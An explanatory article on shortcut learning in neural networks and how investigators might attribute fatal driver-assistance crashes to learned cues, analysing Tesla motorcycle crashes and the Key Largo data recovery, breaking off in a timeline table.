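# How investigators find the learned shortcut behind a fatal AI failure

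## What is a learned shortcut, and why can it go unnoticed until someone is hurt?

A learned shortcut is a rule that a machine-learning system picks up from its training examples and that works only while some convenient cue accompanies the thing the system is supposed to recognise. Machine-learning systems now steer cars and read medical scans, and when one contributes to a death, investigators may have to find out which cue it relied on. In ordinary software, engineers write the rules, such as a speed above which the car ignores stationary objects, and anyone with access to the code can look them up. What a trained network has learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers, and even the engineers who trained it cannot simply read the rules from those numbers.

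A system's learned policy is the part that training produces and that turns sensor input into decisions. A learned heuristic is any regularity that a trained model uses to reach its outputs, such as judging a vehicle's distance from the spacing of its tail lights. Many learned heuristics work well, and human drivers rely on plenty of their own. A learned heuristic counts as a shortcut when it succeeds on the training and test data but fails once the cue no longer matches what it stands for. Whether a heuristic is a shortcut therefore depends partly on where people use the system.

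### How training produces shortcuts and testing misses them

The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had previously described under separate names. One of the older names is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans could not answer when he could not see a face. The simplest example in the 2020 paper is a network that recognises cows well but fails when shown a cow on a beach, because it had been relying on the grass.

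Training makes this kind of result likely. Engineers show the network a photograph, compare its answer with the correct label, compute the size of the error (the loss), and adjust the network's internal weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this, often millions of times. Nothing in the procedure refers to cows as animals. Any feature that lowers the loss gains influence, and if nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, green texture lowers the loss about as well as the outline of a cow. Grass may also be easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that with the most common loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual method of adjusting the weights also favours simple functions.

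Engineers usually test a network by setting aside a random part of the data before training and measuring accuracy on it afterwards. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, because it does badly on new ones, but it cannot catch reliance on a cue that holds throughout the source, because the test pictures contain the same cue. Suppose engineers have 10,000 animal photographs in which every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. They train on 8,000 and test on the other 2,000. A rule that detects grass and a rule that detects cows will agree on all 2,000. Even if one cow in a hundred stood somewhere else, the grass rule would still get at least 99 percent of the pictures right, a score most people would be pleased with.

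In a small experiment in the same paper, researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new images of the same kind, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fitted the original images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so no score on images from that source could have shown which one the network had learned.

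Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how weak the pressure against a shortcut can be. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and compare the best possible model that uses both the question and the image with the best possible model that uses the question alone. The difference between their expected losses is

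I(A; V | Q),

which is the amount of information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the wording of the question nearly gives the answer away, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly distinguishes a model that looks from a model that does not. More data from the same source leaves the difference where it was. The argument carries over to the cows if one puts the grass in the place of the question and the rest of the picture in the place of the image.

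Evidence from 2026 suggests that very large models still rely on learned shortcuts, despite their far more varied training data. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time (GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six widely used tests of visual understanding without the images. The models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray test, again without images. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and, by more than 10 percent on average, the radiologists. The held-out questions came from the same source as the training questions, so they still contained whatever patterns in the wording gave the answers away. In the first experiment, guessing alone would earn some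 marks on multiple-choice questions, and a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it has it. Even so, the experiment shows that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that a model used the images.

Driving data have a similar weakness. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that a random sample from the company's fleet would consist mostly of boring highway driving. A shortcut that works in ordinary traffic can therefore go unnoticed in both the test set and a very large number of real journeys, because the car behaves exactly as it would if it had learned the right rule. The remedy is to test on data that separate the cue from the object, such as pictures of cows on beaches, but someone must first suspect that the system relies on the grass, or happen to collect the right pictures. For a driving system,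 the first such picture may come from a public road at night, with a person in the car's path.

### From the camera to the brakes

Engineers traditionally divide a driving system into stages, each with its own software. When a lorry slows down ahead of the car, detection finds something in one region of the camera image, and classification labels it as a lorry. Tracking links this sighting to those from moments before, so that the system has one object with a position and a speed. Prediction extends the lorry's path over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), which treats detection and classification as parts of a single perception module, notes that this modular design makes debugging simpler.

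Each stage of the driving system passes on a result that a person can read, such as a box around an object, a label, a speed or a predicted path. If the car stored these results in its log, the record of its sensor data, detections, predictions and commands, an investigator can compare them with the physical evidence. A logged distance of 80 metres to a lorry that was 40 metres away suggests a fault in perception. If the logged distance is right but the system wrongly predicted that the lorry would speed up, the fault is more likely in prediction. This narrows the search, but the stages are often trained networks themselves, and a wrong distance in the log doesn't show which feature of the image produced it.

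An end-to-end network merges the stages. It takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, and engineers train the whole network at once. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires a human to supervise. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Elluswamy said Tesla made the change because it is very hard to write code for how people want a car to drive, and because information is lost between perception and planning. He also said that Tesla had used modules before because they were "so much easier to debug". By his estimate, 30 seconds of input can come to about two billion tokens (the units in which the network takes in data), which the network has to reduce to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration.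 He warned that the network could learn spurious correlations in doing so. To counter this, Tesla searches its fleet's data for rare situations and trains on those.

Some evidence suggests that the danger is real in driving networks generally. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, a 2025 paper, aims to suppress a shortcut in which end-to-end models rely on the car's own motion and neglect the scene around it. This shortcut would lower the loss because a car going straight at a steady speed will usually still be doing so a moment later. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, cite earlier work in which models reached competitive scores from the car's motion and navigation instructions, without camera images.

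An end-to-end network can be partly interpretable. Elluswamy said that engineers can prompt Tesla's network to produce a three-dimensional map of occupied space, a list of objects, or an explanation in words. An investigator would want these outputs but should be careful with them, because he described everything except the control actions as auxiliary. If an auxiliary output shows a lorry in the right place, that does not prove that the braking command depended on the lorry.

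Other designs lie in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects, their attributes and the elements of the road, with a separate layer that checks each proposed path. A Waymo researcher, quoted from an interview in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, said that "end-to-end" refers to a training strategy and does not rule out modules. Waymo has since argued, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes its decisions. That claim deserves some skepticism because Waymo is criticising its competitors' products, but Elluswamy's remark about debugging supports it. For an investigator, the label therefore matters less than which intermediate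 outputs the particular software version produced and stored.

### What an investigator has to show

To attribute a death to a shortcut, an investigator has to show that the cue was present, that the system used it, and that the outcome would have been different without it.

Whether the cue was present is mostly a physical question that video, photographs or wreckage may settle. The relevant scene is what the sensors captured, which can be quite different from what a witness saw if there was glare or the camera image was coarse.

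It is harder to show that a model used a cue, because a cue can be visible and fit the error perfectly without having caused it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often a plausible explanation fails. The researchers started with 11,225 mistakes that GPT-4o had made on questions about images. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of those cases, the researchers generated pairs of artificial scenes with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without, such as a sunny day with and without an umbrella. They kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124 cases. About a third of the explanations that reviewers had accepted were therefore dropped, although the artificial images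 may account for some of that.

An investigator who removes a suspected cue and sees the model's decision change also needs a control, in which removing something irrelevant leaves the decision the same. Oh and Lee trained vision-language models on videos of road accidents, then masked objects in the scenes to see whether the models' decisions about braking changed. People change their decision when the object that caused the accident disappears, and otherwise keep it. The models changed theirs about equally often whichever kind of object the researchers masked. An investigator who removed only the suspected cue from such a scene could easily have mistaken the changed decision for evidence that the model relied on that cue in particular. Interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a network, offer another way to check whether a model uses a cue.

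A system may have used a bad cue and misjudged a distance in a crash that would have happened anyway. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) when a stationary obstacle first becomes visible 50 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes at once, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 64 metres to stop, so a system with flawless perception would also have hit the obstacle. But braking would have slowed the car to about 14 metres per second by the time it hit, and a person might survive that impact when they would be less likely to survive one at 30. The investigator therefore has to specify whether they are explaining the collision or the death, since the shortcut may account for one but not the other.

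## Did Teslas mistake a motorcycle's tail lights for a distant car's?

In July 2022, two Teslas hit motorcycles on American freeways at night, and both riders died. At 4:47 a.m. on 7 July, a Model Y travelling east in the carpool lane of State Route 91 in Riverside, California, hit a man riding a Yamaha V-Star ahead of it. At about 1:09 a.m. on 24 July, a Model 3 hit the back of a Harley-Davidson in the carpool lane of Interstate 15 near Draper, Utah, throwing off its rider, Landon Embry. These details come from police statements reported in CBS News' *U.S. agency probes Tesla crashes that killed 2 motorcyclists* (2022). The Utah driver told police he had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system for keeping a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The California police had not yet established whether the Riverside car was using it. The National Highway Traffic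 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, suspected that both cars were using Autopilot and sent teams to investigate.

The motorcycle channel FortNine offered an explanation in a video, which RideApart's *Here's Why Tesla's Autopilot Might Have A Problem Seeing Motorcycles* summarises. Both motorcycles were cruisers with low tail lights set close together. At night a camera may pick up little of a vehicle except its lights, and Tesla had been dropping radar to rely on cameras alone. The software could therefore have mistaken the motorcycles' lights for those of a car much farther away. RideApart called this "just a theory".

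Some premises of the tail-light explanation are less certain than they seem. The police statements identify the motorcycles but do not describe their tail lights. No published account establishes whether either car had radar, or whether its software was still using it. Radar measures distance from the echo of a radio signal and closing speed from the shift in the signal's frequency, so the spacing of the lights does not affect these measurements. Tesla removed radar gradually, finishing with the Model S and Model X in February 2022. Common Tread's *Federal officials investigating two recent crashes involving Teslas that killed motorcyclists* (2022) identifies the cars as a 2021 Model Y and a 2020 Model 3, and the Model 3 may well have left the factory with radar.

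### How lamp spacing could give a false distance

A single camera image contains directions but no distances. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cover exactly the same part of the picture, so software that works out distance from size in the image also needs a figure for the object's real size. Suppose two lamps are a distance W apart and a distance Z from the camera. Their images fall a distance w apart on the sensor, which sits behind the lens at the focal length f. The triangles in front of the lens and behind it have the same shape, so w/f = W/Z, and therefore

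Z = fW / w.

With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels (a round number for illustration), a car's tail lights that are 1.5 metres apart and 150 metres away appear 10 pixels apart. So do a motorcycle's lamps that are 0.3 metres apart and 30 metres away. If the software applies the car's spacing to the motorcycle, it calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 10, or 150 metres, which is five times the true distance. This factor is the assumed spacing divided by the true spacing, so it is the same at every distance.

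A network could learn this formula without an engineer writing it into the software. Nearly all the pairs of tail lights that a car films at night belong to cars, vans and lorries, so a network that treated every pair as roughly a car's width apart would do well in training. But it would mistake a motorcycle with twin lamps, which are closer together, for a more distant car. This makes the shortcut plausible, but it is not evidence that Tesla's network learned it.

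The height of the lamps in the image could also help the network recognise that the motorcycle is close. On a flat road, a motorcycle lamp 0.8 metres lower than the camera appears about 27 pixels below the horizon at 30 metres. A car's lamps might be 0.6 metres lower than the camera, and at 150 metres they would appear only 4 pixels below the horizon. But a network might give this cue little weight, because the horizon is hard to find at night and hills or a pitching car would make the cue less reliable. The Tesla's headlights should also light up some of the rider at 30 metres. The hypothesis holds only if the spacing of the lamps outweighs both their height and the visible parts of the rider.

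### Why a false distance is not enough

A more serious difficulty is that overestimating every distance by the same factor does not change the estimated time to contact, meaning the time until the vehicles meet if the closing speed stays constant. Suppose the car is travelling at 33 metres per second (about 74 miles per hour) and the motorcycle at 25. The gap closes at 8 metres per second, so from 30 metres the time to contact is 30/8 = 3.75 seconds. After one second, the true distance has fallen from 30 to 22 metres, and the estimated distance, always five times the true distance, has fallen from 150 to 110. Software that calculates speed from these estimates will get a closing speed of 40 metres per second, so its estimated time to contact is also 150/40 = 3.75 seconds.

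The error cancels because it multiplies the distance and the closing speed by the same factor. Software can calculate time to contact without either value, by dividing the spacing of the lamps in the image by the rate at which that spacing grows, w / (dw/dt). A car that brakes when time to contact falls below a threshold would therefore brake at the right moment, even if its estimate of the motorcycle's distance were badly wrong.

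A constant error of scale would make a car brake too hard for motorcycles if it brakes according to the deceleration it needs. To match the motorcycle's speed before reaching it, the car must slow down at a rate of v²/2Z, where v is the closing speed. The true figures give 64/60, or about 1.1 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking, while the false ones give 1,600/300, or about 5.3, which is hard braking. The false figures also imply that the motorcycle is moving at 33 − 40 = −7 metres per second, so the software would calculate that a vehicle showing red tail lights was reversing down the freeway towards the car.

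The hypothesis therefore needs another part, most likely an estimate of speed that does not come from the false distances. The network might have learned that a vehicle ahead on a freeway usually moves at about the speed of the traffic. If it estimated the motorcycle's speed at 30 metres per second, the car would seem to be closing at only 3 metres per second, and a gap of 150 metres would leave 50 seconds. The network might fall back on such a default because close-set lamps give it little information about speed. With the camera in the example, the spacing of the motorcycle's lamps would grow from 10 pixels to 13.6 over a whole second, or by about a quarter of a pixel in a tenth of a second. A car's lamps at the same true distance would spread from 50 pixels to 68 over the same second.

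Another possibility is that some part of the software discards implausible results. A tracker might treat a vehicle reversing at 7 metres per second on a freeway as a measurement error. If the tracker set the speed to zero, the time to contact would be 150/33, or about 4.5 seconds, and the car should still brake roughly on time. If it instead substituted an ordinary traffic speed or dropped the object, the car might not brake in time. The death would then have required both the learned shortcut and a hand-written rule.

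Another possibility is that the car responded to distance alone. Whether that would cause a crash depends on how much slower the motorcycle was going. With a closing speed of 8 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs less than 5 metres to match the motorcycle's speed, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It would estimate that distance as about 23 metres, and even a system that used only distance should have reacted before a vehicle seemed that close at freeway speed. But if the car is doing 34 metres per second and the rider has slowed to 15, the car needs about 26 metres, which it would estimate as 129 metres. If it started to brake when it estimated an ordinary two-second gap of 68 metres, the motorcycle would actually be less than 14 metres away, and the car would hit it. The published accounts do not give the motorcycle's speed in either crash.

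### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis is right, the crashes should happen mainly in the dark, because in daylight the outline of the rider and motorcycle gives a better idea of size. They should involve motorcycles with two tail lights, since a single lamp has no spacing to misread, and Teslas that had no radar or were not using it. The car's log should contain a distance several times too long. If the software used a default speed, the logged distances should also shrink much faster than the logged speeds would allow. A log with the right distance would rule out the hypothesis for that crash. If the recording survives, engineers could also replay it with only the spacing of the lamps changed.

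Darkness is weak evidence for the tail-light explanation, because unassisted drivers also hit motorcycles at night, and according to the police the Utah driver "did not see" Embry either. The explanation's other predictions would be better tests, but the public accounts leave out the lamp spacing, radar and logged distance needed to check them.

Other motorcycle deaths offer little evidence on this question. In 2025 the website FuelArc searched NHTSA's crash reports back to 2022 and counted five motorcyclists killed in crashes involving Teslas with driver assistance, and none in such crashes involving any other make. Futurism reported that the Tesla had front-end damage in four of the five crashes, and concluded that the software was failing to register motorcyclists until it was too late. But front-end damage could also occur if the software detected the motorcycle promptly but had too little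 room to avoid it, or if the driver had a foot on the accelerator.

The comparison with other makers is also weaker than it sounds. Teslas account for most of the crashes in the federal data, more than 1,400 of about 1,700 according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tesla and other ‘self-driving’ cars are changing Utah roads* (2024). If motorcycle deaths followed each maker's share of the reports, all five would involve Teslas about 38 percent of the time (1,400/1,700 to the fifth power). This estimate is rough because Tesla learns of crashes through its cars' data connections and so reports more minor ones than its rivals do. Its share of fatal crashes could be smaller, which would make five out of five more surprising. Still, the count can't show that Teslas have a special problem with motorcycles, let alone with their tail lights.

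KayLeadfoot, who wrote the FuelArc article, doubted the tail-light explanation. In *Self-Driving Teslas Rear-End Motorcyclists, Killing at Least 5*, an online discussion of the article, he objected that "many of the crashes are in broad daylight" and that the motorcycles were of very different types. He had identified a Kawasaki Vulcan, a Yamaha V-Star and a Yamaha YZF-R6, a sports bike with high-mounted lights. He suspected a more general weakness in judging distance with cameras, which would cause errors by day and night.

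His point about the variety of models is fair, but he overstates the one about daylight, at least for the crashes that other records identify. The V-Star matches the Riverside crash and the Vulcan matches a fatal crash in Boca Raton, Florida, both of which happened at night. Only the YZF-R6 crash, near Seattle, happened in daylight. If the Draper crash is also among FuelArc's five, at most two of them can have happened in daylight.

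### The later crashes

The Boca Raton crash superficially fits the hypothesis. At about 2:11 a.m. on 26 August 2022, a Model 3 hit a Kawasaki Vulcan S from behind, according to RideApart's *Tesla Autopilot Involvement Suspected In Third Motorcyclist Death In 2022*, and the sheriff's office reported that the driver was using Autopilot. But Boca Post's *Boca Raton Lawyer Facing Charges For Last Year’s Deadly DUI Crash* (2023) gives the driver's blood alcohol as 0.211, more than two and a half times the usual American limit of 0.08. A news report quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *FL Tesla Kills Motorcyclist, Owner Pleads Guilty to Homicide* puts the car's speed at more than twice the 45 mph limit. At 90 mph, twice the limit, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 115 metres to stop.

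Such a speed suggests that the driver was pressing the accelerator, though the available accounts don't prove it. In another discussion, *Self-Driving Teslas Are Fatally Striking Motorcyclists More Than Any Other Brand*, FuelArc's author defended counting the crash. He pointed out that the driver had said in court filings that the system was active, and argued that traffic-aware cruise control, the part of Autopilot that adjusts speed, should slow the car for a motorcycle even when the driver is accelerating. That may be a reasonable complaint about how the car is designed to weigh the driver's commands against its own, but a car that estimated distance perfectly could behave the same way.

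The death near Seattle has by far the fullest public record, which suggests that the car did not mistake the motorcycle's tail lights for a distant car's. Washington State Patrol's *Case Summary* describes a sunny afternoon, 19 April 2024, with stop-and-go traffic moving at 4 to 6 miles per hour. Jeffrey Nissen had stopped on his motorcycle, a YZF-R6. The driver of the 2022 Model S behind him was using Full Self-Driving and told officers that he had been distracted by his phone. The police obtained the car's data with a search warrant. The driver had activated Full Self-Driving at 3:40 p.m. Two minutes later he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's chosen speed, and the car warned him that it could not detect his hands on the wheel. It then detected a possible collision and applied its emergency brakes. The driver pressed the accelerator again, which cancelled the braking,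 and the car ran over Nissen.

The car had therefore detected a hazard and begun to act on it. Perhaps it should have done so sooner, and it is debatable whether pressing the accelerator should cancel emergency braking. The crash happened in daylight, at walking pace and at close range, so the conditions that would make tail lights misleading were absent. Tesla's switch to an end-to-end network had probably also changed the software a good deal since 2022. The crash is evidence against tail lights explaining every motorcycle death, but it doesn't settle whether they explain the two crashes of July 2022.

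Nissen's family has sued Tesla. According to their lawyers' announcement on Business Wire, the complaint alleges that Tesla has long known that Autopilot has trouble identifying motorcycles and other small vehicles. Proof of this would matter for the earlier crashes too, but it wouldn't show how Autopilot fails. A network can fail to detect a motorcycle, detect it but classify it as a car, or classify it correctly but get its distance wrong. Under the tail-light hypothesis, the network detects something but gets its distance wrong.

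The most recent case is a fatal crash in Moraine, Ohio, on 23 July 2025. The local press reported it as a collision between a three-wheeled motorcycle and a sedan. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* (2026) matched it to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA by place, month, time and type of crash. Tesla listed the car as a 2024 Model X travelling at 49 mph, with driver assistance "Verified Engaged". Electrek places the death in a pattern of Teslas hitting motorcycles from behind or failing to yield to them. This crash fits the tail-light hypothesis poorly. It happened at a junction at about 8:15 p.m., before sunset in Ohio in July, and the accounts do not establish which way the rider was facing. If he was crossing the car's path, his tail lights were not pointing at its cameras. A three-wheeler's tail lights may also be much farther apart than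 an ordinary motorcycle's.

### What the Utah record adds

Of the two original crashes, only the one in Utah has a public account of what the car did. In 2022 Common Tread wrote that the sensors apparently had not detected the motorcycle. But two years later Sim Gill, the district attorney for Salt Lake County, told The Salt Lake Tribune that his investigators had learned the Tesla detected the motorcycle and tried to stop nearly a second before the driver pressed the brakes. "It reacted to the hazard sooner than a human being could have reacted," Gill said. Prosecutors decided not to charge the driver.

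Gill's account, if it is right, rules out the simplest explanation, that the car never detected the motorcycle. It does not rule out a misjudged distance, because a car that mistook the lamps for a distant car's might still brake, but too late. "Nearly a second before the driver" doesn't show how late the car braked, because the driver's own timing is missing. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its Autopilot investigation, gives a rough guide. In crashes of this type where the agency could identify the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. If the Utah driver was typical, his car began to brake less than two seconds before it hit Embry. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for that long would slow the car by less than 14 metres per second, which may or may not have been enough.

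The crash may also have happened without a learned shortcut. The Tesla was travelling at 75 to 80 mph, according to the lawsuit that Embry's parents filed in 2024. Embry crossed a double white line into its lane, and the Utah Highway Patrol reported that he was slowing down as he did so. Gill's investigators thought he may have been trying to reach the shoulder to help someone in a stalled car. If he entered the lane a short distance ahead while slowing down, the Tesla could have hit him even if it had estimated his distance perfectly. According to the lawsuit, he signalled for several seconds first, which would have given the car and its driver more warning.

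The tail-light hypothesis can explain the lane change, but only with more speculation. Software works out how far an object is to one side by multiplying its direction by its distance, so a distance five times too long also puts the object five times too far to the side. A motorcycle in the next lane, 3.7 metres over, would seem to be 18.5 metres over, about five lanes away. The software would probably not prepare for a vehicle that far over to merge, and might respond only when the motorcycle was almost straight ahead. That would look like an ordinary late reaction to someone cutting in. An investigator would need both the distance the car logged when Embry entered the lane and an independent measurement of the actual distance to tell the two apart.

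The official documents contain neither figure. NHTSA's list of 14 fatal crashes from the Autopilot investigation includes one that matches Draper, a 2020 Model 3 in Utah that struck something in its path. No entry matches Riverside or Boca Raton. The agency had set aside crashes in which the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged, and Riverside may have been one of those. If Autopilot was off in Riverside, that crash is not evidence about Autopilot, which leaves only one of the two crashes that inspired the hypothesis. The agency's summary focuses on how weakly the system kept drivers engaged and does not mention motorcycles, tail lights or errors in judging distance. NHTSA does not appear to have published a separate report on either crash.

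The Utah lawsuit is no more specific about the mechanism. The complaint, as quoted by Claims Journal (2024), argues that the cameras and other sensors "should have identified the hazard posed by Decedent's motorcycle". Tesla had released no statement about the two deaths when Common Tread reported on them. In 2024 it did not answer The Salt Lake Tribune's questions, and it had not yet filed a response in court.

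No published federal report, court record or statement from Tesla is known to confirm or refute the tail-light hypothesis. The geometry shows how the error could arise, but also that it would not cause a crash without a second fault, and it is a guess that Tesla's software had one. The late braking in Utah fits the hypothesis, but it fits equally well with a rider who slowed down while changing lanes. In 2022 Tesla had not yet switched to an end-to-end network, so its cars' software probably calculated an explicit distance to each vehicle ahead. If the Utah car stored those distances, a few seconds of that data could settle most of the question.

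## What evidence survives a crash, and who can read it?

A modern car leaves several records of a crash, and the easiest to read show the least about what its software had learned. Police can photograph skid marks without help, but they usually depend on the manufacturer for the driving computer's log or a copy of the trained network.

### From skid marks to the model

Skid marks, wreckage and video let investigators work out where everything was and how fast it was moving. They can also show whether a suspected cue was present, such as the spacing of the tail lights on the Harley-Davidson in Utah. But systems with different learned heuristics can leave identical skid marks, so scene evidence can't establish that a system used a particular shortcut, though it can rule one out if the cue was missing.

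The event data recorder is a small memory unit, usually in the module that fires the airbags. It stores speed, accelerator use and brake use for a few seconds before the impact, and the change in speed during the impact. Anyone with the right commercial tool and legal permission can read it. Its data may prove that a car never slowed down, but it doesn't record what the cameras picked up.

The car's event data recorder may hold nothing about a collision with a motorcycle. Under US rules, a recorder has to capture an event only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag fires. Suppose a car weighing 1,900 kilograms with its driver runs into a motorcycle and rider weighing 380, closing at 8 metres per second as in the earlier example. If the two move on together, the car loses 8 × 380/2,280, or about 1.3 metres per second, which is less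 than 5 kilometres per hour.

Telematics are the data a car sends to its manufacturer over the mobile network. They can include the state of the driver-assistance system, the alerts it gave and how the driver used the pedals, so they are good evidence for distinguishing the driver's actions from the car's. In the crash near Seattle, police used this kind of data to establish that the driver had cancelled the emergency braking. But the manufacturer decides what the car sends, and a record of pedals and alerts doesn't show which cue led the system to its decision.

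The driving computer's log is the first of these records to contain the network's outputs. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators used such a log to trace how the system kept changing its label for her. If the tail-light hypothesis is correct, the log would show the false distance, though the log alone may not show which cue produced it.

To find the cue, engineers need the exact version of the model that was driving. They can run it on the recorded scene with one cue changed, or examine its internal activity. The version matters because manufacturers update the software over the air, and retraining can replace one heuristic with another without any engineer intending it. A newer version that handles the scene correctly is therefore little evidence about the one in the crash.

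### The search for the Key Largo data

The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* produced an unusually detailed public account of how such evidence can go missing. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, towards a T-junction. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Beth Bloom, a federal judge in southern Florida, sets out these facts, which the two sides largely agreed on.

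After a crash, a Tesla of this kind gathers its video and sensor data into one compressed file, which the company calls a snapshot. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video", which overlays the software's detections and planned path on the camera footage. According to Electrek (2025), which worked from the trial transcript, McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe the deletion as standard practice. The car "unlinked" its copy, meaning it marked the file for deletion. The contents of an unlinked file can stay on the memory chip until the computer overwrites them.

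Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol removed the Autopilot computer and the unit behind the central screen. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that Riso contacted Tesla's deputy general counsel that May. The lawyer asked him to make his request by letter and put him in touch with a technician at a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables. Riso took both units there in June. He later testified that after about half an hour, the technician told him the file was corrupted.

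The technician swore at first that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the inspection. He had no training in forensic recovery and had never done such a download. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the families, explained that switching the computer on was risky because it starts automatic processes, possibly including a software update, in the same memory that held the deleted snapshot. An update could also replace the network that had been controlling the car, so an investigator who wants the snapshot or the network should copy the memory before anyone turns the computer on.

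Tesla gave Riso the records from the car's central screen and one forward-facing video. He closed his investigation more than a year after the crash without knowing what Autopilot had detected.

The families began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's explanation of what went wrong. The company normally files a snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It did find the forward-facing video and some diagnostic data. In a letter that Kushner quotes, one of its outside lawyers wrote that "Tesla cannot produce an 'augmented' clip."

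In August 2024 the families' lawyers obtained the two units from the highway patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The lawyers were consulting a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart, and he objected strongly. Instead, the two sides inspected the units together that October. Jason Lewis, a forensic examiner who had worked on cybersecurity for the US Secret Service, checked each step and made four identical copies of the data so nobody had to experiment on the original.

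Greentheonly read the contents at the chip level, without Tesla's extraction software. Working on a copy in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he found the unlinked data within minutes, and entries showing that the car had sent the snapshot and Tesla had received it. Over the next few days he used the data to make the augmented video that Tesla had been unable to supply.

Tesla then acknowledged that it had had the snapshot from the start. It called the failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence, and its lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". The families accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence. Bloom did not find enough evidence of that, but she ruled that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the families' costs of recovering and testing the data. Electrek's description of a years-long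 campaign of deception goes well beyond her finding.

An Autopilot manager testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the data from the central database, most likely as part of a large batch. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's statement that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers "all along". The deletion may have removed only one copy or the index entries, but the published accounts don't settle whether it did.

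The recovery took a lot of luck. The chip survived the crash, the police kept it, and the visit to the service centre did not overwrite the file. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Owners can also lose the evidence by letting an insurer take the wreck. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises owners to have the insurer hold the car until they know what happened.

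### What the recovered data did and did not explain

The car had detected a stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave McGee no warning of any of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at speeds up to 90 mph.

The table combines times from the court's order with distances from other accounts. The conversions between time and distance assume a steady 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second.

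| Time before impact | Distance from impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | Not given | The car displays an alert that cruise control will not brake while the driver is overriding it |
| 3.9 seconds | 107 metres (350 feet) | Radar detects the stationary Tahoe, according to the families' lawyers, who put the distance at "over 350 feet" |
| 1.9 seconds | 52 metres (170 feet) | The augmented video shows a detected vehicle |
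| 1.65 seconds | 46 metres (150 feet) | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert and records no cause |
| 1.3 seconds | 35 metres (116 feet) | The augmented video shows a detected pedestrian |

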